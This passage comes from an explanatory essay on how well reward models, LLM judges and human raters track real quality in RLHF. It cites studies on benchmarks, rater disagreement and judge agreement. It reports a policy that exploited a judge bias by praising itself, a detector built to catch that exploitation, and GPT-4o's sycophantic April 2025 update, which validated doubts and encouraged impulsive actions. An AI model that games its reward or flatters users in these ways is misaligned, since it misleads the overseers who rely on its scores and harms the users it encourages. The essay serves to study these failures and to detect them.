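The policy that learned to praise itself scored almost 10 points lower on IFBench than one trained ordinarily, yet it had the highest Arena-Hard score in the table. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may reward some of the same habits. The Arena-Hard differences are small and could be noise, but even then the judge's scores did not reflect how much worse the policy had become at following instructions.

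The team also built a detector, a language-model agent that reads the training logs without seeing the clean score. It compares early and late answers, guesses which shortcut the policy has learned, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it began. The best version raised an alarm in all six runs. In five, it was within 16 steps of the reference onset. In the sixth, where the fixed layout spread gradually, it was 82 steps late. A simpler monitor that examined a few answers at fixed intervals missed three of the six.

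Detection can work when the answer is known, at least for a single, obvious shortcut. But the team tested the detectors only on runs where exploitation had happened, so their false-alarm rate is unknown. Testing them on the two runs where the policy never exploited the bias would have been a useful start. The planted bonus was also worth half the range of the ordinary score, and a real judge's biases are likely to be smaller and mixed together.

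### How closely the judges match human graders

Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 criteria in each subject as met or not met. The table shows macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies the criteria that experts marked as met and those they marked as not met. Perfect agreement scores 100.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
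|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The experts' marks support the choice of weak and strong judges, but they don't show that the panel is better than the strong training judge, so the panel may be wrong when the two disagree. The combined marks of three judges were also no closer to the experts' marks than those of the best single judge.

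Each panel member agreed with the majority of the other two on 95% to 97% of criteria. This suggests that the judges agree with one another more than with the experts, although this agreement rate isn't the same measure as macro-F1. Some of the difference is probably due to noise in the experts' marks, since Mahmoud and colleagues say the macro-F1 scores are in the range of agreement between human graders on similar tasks.

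The experts marked answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, neither of which had been trained against these judges, so the comparison shows how well the panel marks ordinary answers but not whether it can be trusted on heavily optimized ones. Experts could have tested the exploitation rate directly by checking a few hundred of the credits that the panel rejected.

Wang and colleagues checked the clean judge's scores on answers from their own training runs. Two of the researchers scored answers from 24 points in training, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is reasonably close, but the average doesn't show whether the judge was too generous or too strict. A judge that scored every self-praising answer 0.095 too high would get the same result as one that made random errors of that size, but only the first would hide drift.

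## How well reward models and raters stand for human judgement

Reward models can depart from human judgement by mispredicting which answer a rater will choose, or by correctly predicting a choice that the rater would regret after checking the facts or following the advice. A reward model that predicts raters' choices more accurately makes fewer errors of the first kind, but it also reproduces more of the raters' mistakes.

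### Clear differences and close calls

Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose. Touvron and colleagues used these ratings to break down the accuracy of their two reward models, shown here as percentages:

| Reward model and test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness data | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |
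| Safety model, helpfulness data | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Safety model, safety data | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness model, safety data | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |

The helpfulness model is fairly reliable when one answer is much more helpful than the other, but barely better than chance when the difference is negligible. Its overall accuracy therefore depends on how many of the test pairs are close in helpfulness. Suppose that early in a project 30% of pairs fall in the first column, 30% in the second, 25% in the third and 15% in the fourth. The model's accuracy would be about 68%. If the policies improve and their answers become more alike, the mix might shift to 5%, 20%, 35% and 40%, and accuracy would drop to about 61% even though the reward model hadn't changed. By the formula used earlier for Llama 2, the team would then need 2.8 times as many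 prompts to detect the same change in win rate.

Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the policy. That is reasonable for training, since choosing the worse of two nearly equal answers does users little harm. They also changed the training loss to require a larger score gap when annotators had expressed a stronger preference, and found that this helped most on pairs that were easy to tell apart. But a team that compares successive versions of a policy will mostly see answers of similar quality. If the reward model's errors on these pairs consistently favour longer answers, for example, many small errors can add up to a false improvement.

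A reward model with an accuracy of 54.7% on pairs of similar answers isn't necessarily bad, because people's choices on such pairs may be hard to predict too. Touvron and colleagues report that annotators also agreed with one another less when the answers were similar. If 55% of people prefer one answer and 45% the other, even a perfect reward model will match only 55% of individual choices.

The safety model's results on helpfulness data are more worrying for a held-out check. Even when annotators thought one answer was significantly more helpful, the safety model scored that answer higher only 64.6% of the time. Close calls can't explain a rate that low, and the model had mostly learned to score something other than helpfulness.

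### Why Anthropic's preference model predicted too much progress

Anthropic's preference model predicted much larger gains during training than crowdworkers reported. Bai and colleagues compared the two by expressing both as Elo scores, a rating scale from chess. On this scale, a lead of 174 points corresponds to a difference of 1 in preference-model score, or a predicted win rate of 73%.

They suggested three possible causes. The first was that the preference model and the crowdworkers had seen different conversations. During training, the policy wrote one answer at the end of a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworker tests, two policies each wrote an answer at every step, and the conversation continued from the one the worker chose. A weaker policy could therefore build on a stronger one's good answers, which may have narrowed the difference between them.

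Another possibility was that score gaps can't be added together as the formula assumes. If A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C, the formula predicts that people will prefer A to C 98% of the time. The true figure could be lower even if both 2-point gaps are accurate. The last possibility was that the preference model overrated the trained policy's answers.

To separate these causes, Bai and colleagues calculated the policy's progress in four ways. This table shows how the comparison works, using invented gains:

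| Measure | Gain in Elo | Equivalent win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-model scores on the training team's held-out prompts | 500 | 95% |
| Preference-model scores on the crowdworkers' conversations | 300 | 85% |
| Preference model's choice in each crowdworker comparison | 290 | 84% |
| Crowdworkers' own choices | 220 | 78% |

In this example, the preference model overestimates progress by 280 points. Changing the conversations accounts for 200 of these, and replacing scores with simple choices accounts for 10. The remaining 70 are the most direct evidence of misjudgement, because the preference model and the crowdworkers are choosing between the same answers.

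In Anthropic's actual results, the change of conversations explained a significant proportion of the discrepancy, while using choices instead of scores made little difference. Bai and colleagues don't give percentages in the text. A team that compared only the first and last rows would have blamed the preference model for a gap that came largely from the test. Before treating a disagreement with people as drift, a team should have its reward models score the same answers that people judged.

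### Does a good benchmark score predict a good reward model?

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark. The most widely used one has been RewardBench, which Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*. Each item contains a prompt, a good answer and a worse one, and the reward model earns a point if it scores the good answer higher. The team favored pairs with a checkable difference, such as a bug or a factual error. They considered older sets of human preferences less suitable, because disagreement between annotators was thought to limit accuracy on them to between 60% and 70%. (The limit must be higher on some of those sets, since Meta's helpfulness model reached 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and 75.5% on OpenAI's summaries.)

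A reward model can do well on checkable pairs and still be poor at predicting people's choices. Tülu 2 70B, a chat model that can also serve as a reward model, was right on 97.5% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs but averaged only 52.8% on the older human preference sets.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) makes the test harder and examines whether scores on it predict how useful a reward model will be. Most of the 1,865 items have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on those. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so reward models are less likely to have trained on them.

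The benchmark predicted best-of-n results well. The team used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its choices was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues deliberately used a fairly weak model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the answers. When they tried stronger models, too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice among them to make much difference. The correlation may therefore be lower for the strong policies that developers most want to improve. Most of the seven tests also have checkable answers, so they don't show how well the benchmark predicts human preferences.

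For reinforcement learning, the benchmark was a much poorer guide. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu policy, then averaged its scores on nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1. This table shows five of the reward models:

| Reward model's starting point and training data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
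| Llama 8B Instruct, both preference datasets | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 8B RL, both preference datasets | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The first reward model had the highest benchmark score of all 17 and chose the best answers, but training against it hardly improved the policy. Training against the fourth, which scored 23 points lower on the benchmark, produced a much better policy.

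The paper's figures give a correlation of about 0.7 between the benchmark score and the result of reinforcement learning across all 17 reward models, but the correlation is about −0.7 without three very poor ones that the team had trained on reversed labels. This doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because five of the remaining reward models had high benchmark scores but were poorly matched to the reinforcement learning setup. Each either started from a different model family or learned from prompts unlike those used in reinforcement learning, and all five produced weaker policies. Among the nine well-matched reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, while the policies' results stayed between 59.5 and 60.7.

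Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. But a held-out reward model only scores finished answers, as in best-of-n, and doesn't have to guide the policy through thousands of training steps. A reward model from another family scored such answers well in these tests, so a benchmark may be more useful for choosing a held-out model than for choosing a primary one. However, best-of-16 is mild optimization, and a reward model that ranks those answers well may still be inaccurate on answers from a heavily trained policy.

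The reinforcement learning results don't show which reward models resist overoptimization either. For each reward model, the team reported the best checkpoint it found across several training settings, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would be scored at its peak.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found a similar mismatch. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was negatively correlated with how much reinforcement learning improved the policy, while accuracy on prompts from the training set predicted that improvement much better. The paper measured improvement mainly with a gold reward model, but it found similar trends when a GPT model compared the answers. It recommends testing reward models on prompts close to the training prompts. By the same reasoning, a team should test a held-out model on its own policy's answers to its own evaluation prompts.

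### Right answers for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a possible reason why accuracy can mislead. It studies the reasons that generative reward models write out before choosing an answer. In one example, a user is upset about freezing during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and advice in a bulleted list, and the other gives a clinical explanation of anxiety. The reward model correctly chooses the sympathetic answer, but only because that answer uses bullets.

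An accuracy test gives full credit for this choice. In training, though, the policy could earn the same reward by adding bullets to an unsympathetic answer. Lai and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter score:

fidelity score = share of pairs with both the right choice and a sound reason

On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the reward model RRM-32B made the right choice on 74.7% of pairs and Qwen3-14B on 74.1%, so a developer would see little difference between them. But 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound reasons, against 40% of Qwen3-14B's. RRM-32B's fidelity score was 30.6% and Qwen3-14B's was 44.5%. When the same policy was trained against each model, the reward rose in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

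Lai and colleagues then compared several reward models and calculated how well each measure predicted the trained policy's average test score:

| Benchmark | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with fidelity score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.96 |

These correlations seem to come from only seven reward models. With seven points, a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.9, so the data can't rule out a strong link between accuracy and training results. The interval for 0.95 runs from about 0.7 to 0.99, so the evidence for the fidelity score is stronger. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also varied little across the seven models, from about 73% to 76%, so it couldn't predict much.

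Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the reference reasons and decided whether each reward model's reasons matched them. The team checked its decisions against human annotators, but a reward model could still lose points for a valid reason that Gemini hadn't listed. The reasons a reward model writes may also not be what determined its choice. Conventional reward models give no reasons, so developers can't use this test on them.

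### What raters reward

Even a reward model that matches raters' choices perfectly may favour worse answers, because the raters may have chosen badly. A rater usually reads two answers once and picks one. They may not check the facts, run the code or find out later whether the advice worked.

Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful, but asked them to choose the more helpful and honest answer. About 57% of the time, crowdworkers preferred Anthropic's best policy to professional writers playing the assistant. The policy may really have been better, or it may have been better at producing what crowdworkers liked on a quick reading. Bai and colleagues warn against assuming that the result would hold for real tasks. They chose not to focus on honesty because they thought methods other than human feedback might teach it more effectively.

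Persuasive wrong answers are a particular problem because a rater who misses the mistake may reward the answer that contains it. Suppose a rater compares a correct answer with a wrong but more persuasive one. They notice the error with probability d and then choose the correct answer. If they miss it, they choose the correct answer only 35% of the time. The correct answer's win rate is

d + (1 − d) × 35%

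The correct answer wins less than 50% of the time when raters notice fewer than about 23% of the errors. If they notice 10%, it wins only 41.5% of the time, and a reward model that accurately predicts their choices will learn to score the wrong answer higher. The policy can then raise its score by making its errors harder to notice, without becoming more accurate.

The evidence about length is less direct. Lambert and colleagues cite earlier research that found a strong correlation between an answer's length and its reward, but that research measured reward models, not raters, whose preference for length may be much weaker. In the Reddit experiment described earlier, people preferred slightly longer summaries, and training turned that preference into summaries twice as long. A small bias in people's choices can therefore have a large effect once a policy optimizes for it.

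A team could measure such a bias directly by showing raters pairs of responses that differ in only one respect, such as an added compliment or an extra paragraph with no new information. It could also ask people to judge the same pairs twice, first quickly and then with more time, sources and an expert's comments. The share of choices that changed would give a rough estimate of how often raters' quick choices differ from the ones they would endorse on reflection. This comparison would still miss harms that appear only after months of use.

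### When raters disagree

In Meta's human evaluation of Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues measured agreement among the three annotators with Gwet's AC2, a statistic of the form

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Meta's scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, depending on which models the annotators were comparing. Scores were higher when one model was clearly better. They were at the lower end of that range when the models had similar win rates, as with Llama 2-Chat 70B and ChatGPT, which is when a developer most needs a reliable answer.

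A simpler case shows roughly what such a score could mean. With two equally popular choices, chance agreement is 50%, so a score of 0.4 means that two raters agree on 70% of pairs. If every rater picks the majority's choice with the same probability, that probability must be about 82%. (Meta's scores don't convert so neatly, because its annotators used a 7-point scale and AC2 gives partial credit for near misses.)

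Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness, but some reflects real differences in what people want. Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers and 40% prefer detailed ones. A reward model that learns this perfectly will score the short answer about 0.4 higher, since log(0.6 / 0.4) is 0.41. A policy that maximises the score will give everyone short answers. The average rating improves, but 40% of users always get the style they don't want. The Bradley-Terry formula also ignores how much each person cares. If the 60% have only a slight preference and the 40% find short answers useless, the policy will still learn to write short ones.

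*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual people's preferences and reports that its scores predict best-of-n and reinforcement learning results better than other benchmarks do. Such a benchmark would be useful for a product that adapts to each user, but a developer who trains one policy for everyone still has to decide whose preferences count.

Developers already make some of these decisions when they collect the data. Meta gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. It also left out every safety comparison in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, because it believed people would prefer safer answers. That rule may be sensible for a safety model, but the resulting reward model reflects Meta's policy as well as its annotators' choices. A held-out model trained on other people's unfiltered choices might disagree with it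 even if neither model has drifted.

### What averaging can remove

If raters make random mistakes, a reward model can identify the better answer more reliably than any one of them, because it learns from hundreds of thousands of choices and averages the mistakes out.

It can also be better than its measured accuracy suggests. Suppose that each rater makes the majority's choice with probability q, and that the reward model does so with probability a. If their mistakes are unrelated, the model will match an individual rater's choice with probability

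a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

If q is 82%, as in the example above, a reward model that matches 63.2% of individual choices agrees with the majority on about 71% of pairs. Some of its apparent error therefore comes from noise in the raters' choices.

Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that raters share. Suppose raters overrate confident answers by 0.3, and each rating also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The typical error in the average of n ratings is

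√(0.3² + 1/n)

This error is 1.04 for one rating, 0.32 for 100 and 0.30 for 10,000. Beyond a few hundred ratings, extra data makes the team more certain of an answer that is still wrong by 0.3. In the example of the persuasive wrong answer, more raters would only confirm that people prefer it.

A reward model's training data also rarely includes 100 ratings of the same answer. It usually contains one choice on each of many different pairs, so the model has to generalise from the features those pairs share. Noise averages out well for features that appear often, such as a friendly tone in ordinary chat. But if only three training pairs contain a particular kind of legal advice and raters misjudged two of them, the model may learn to score that kind of advice wrongly, however large the full dataset is.

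Expertise creates a similar problem. Suppose 10% of raters understand a medical question and always choose the correct answer, while 60% of the others choose a more confident wrong one. The wrong answer wins 54% of the choices. The reward model will treat the experts' judgements as a minority view, even though they aren't noise. Averaging raters' choices works best when all the raters are trying to judge the same thing, can judge it reasonably well and make unrelated mistakes. It is least useful for specialist advice, subtle errors and flattery.

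A primary reward model, a held-out one and a new group of raters may all favor the same confident error, because the reward models learned from people with the same weakness as the raters. The scores will then agree, and a correction based on a human sample will be close to zero, so neither the held-out check nor the human comparisons described earlier will reveal the problem. To find it, the team needs evidence that doesn't depend on a quick preference, such as checked facts, working code or judgements from experts with enough time to investigate.

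### The GPT-4o update

This problem occurred in practice with GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released a flattering update in April 2025 after users had tested it and liked it. As well as praising people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of memory, and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI also says that user feedback can favor more agreeable answers.

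Changes to the reward that are harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose the main reward signal deducts 0.5 for flattery, and two changes each add 0.3 for it. Either change alone leaves a net penalty of 0.2, but both together produce a net reward of 0.1, so training will encourage flattery. A team therefore needs to run its checks on the combined model, even if every component has passed.

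OpenAI tested the combined model before release, but its A/B tests relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The thumbs ratings were the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. Testing with new users didn't make the measure independent, because they could like flattery for the same reasons as the users whose ratings had trained the model.

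Some expert testers felt that something was wrong with the model, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The company had to weigh a vague concern from a few experts against positive results from users, and it chose to launch, which it later called the wrong decision.

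OpenAI began the rollout on 24 April, and by Sunday 27 April it could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A person may enjoy an answer that supports a bad decision and give it a thumbs-up before discovering the consequences.

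A held-out reward model trained on similar ratings might have missed the problem. But if OpenAI is right that its main reward signal discouraged sycophancy, that signal might have fallen, or risen more slowly, as the policy became more flattering. Plotting each part of the reward separately could have revealed this, even though none of the parts was held out. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did this, and it published no scores from the training run.

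After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try models before launch. It also committed to treating problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.

The sycophancy tests should help with this failure because they measure something that users' approval can hide. The commitment to expert judgement is harder to assess. The testers were right this time, but OpenAI doesn't say how often they had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If it recorded their concerns before each launch and compared them with what happened afterwards, it could learn how much weight those concerns deserve.
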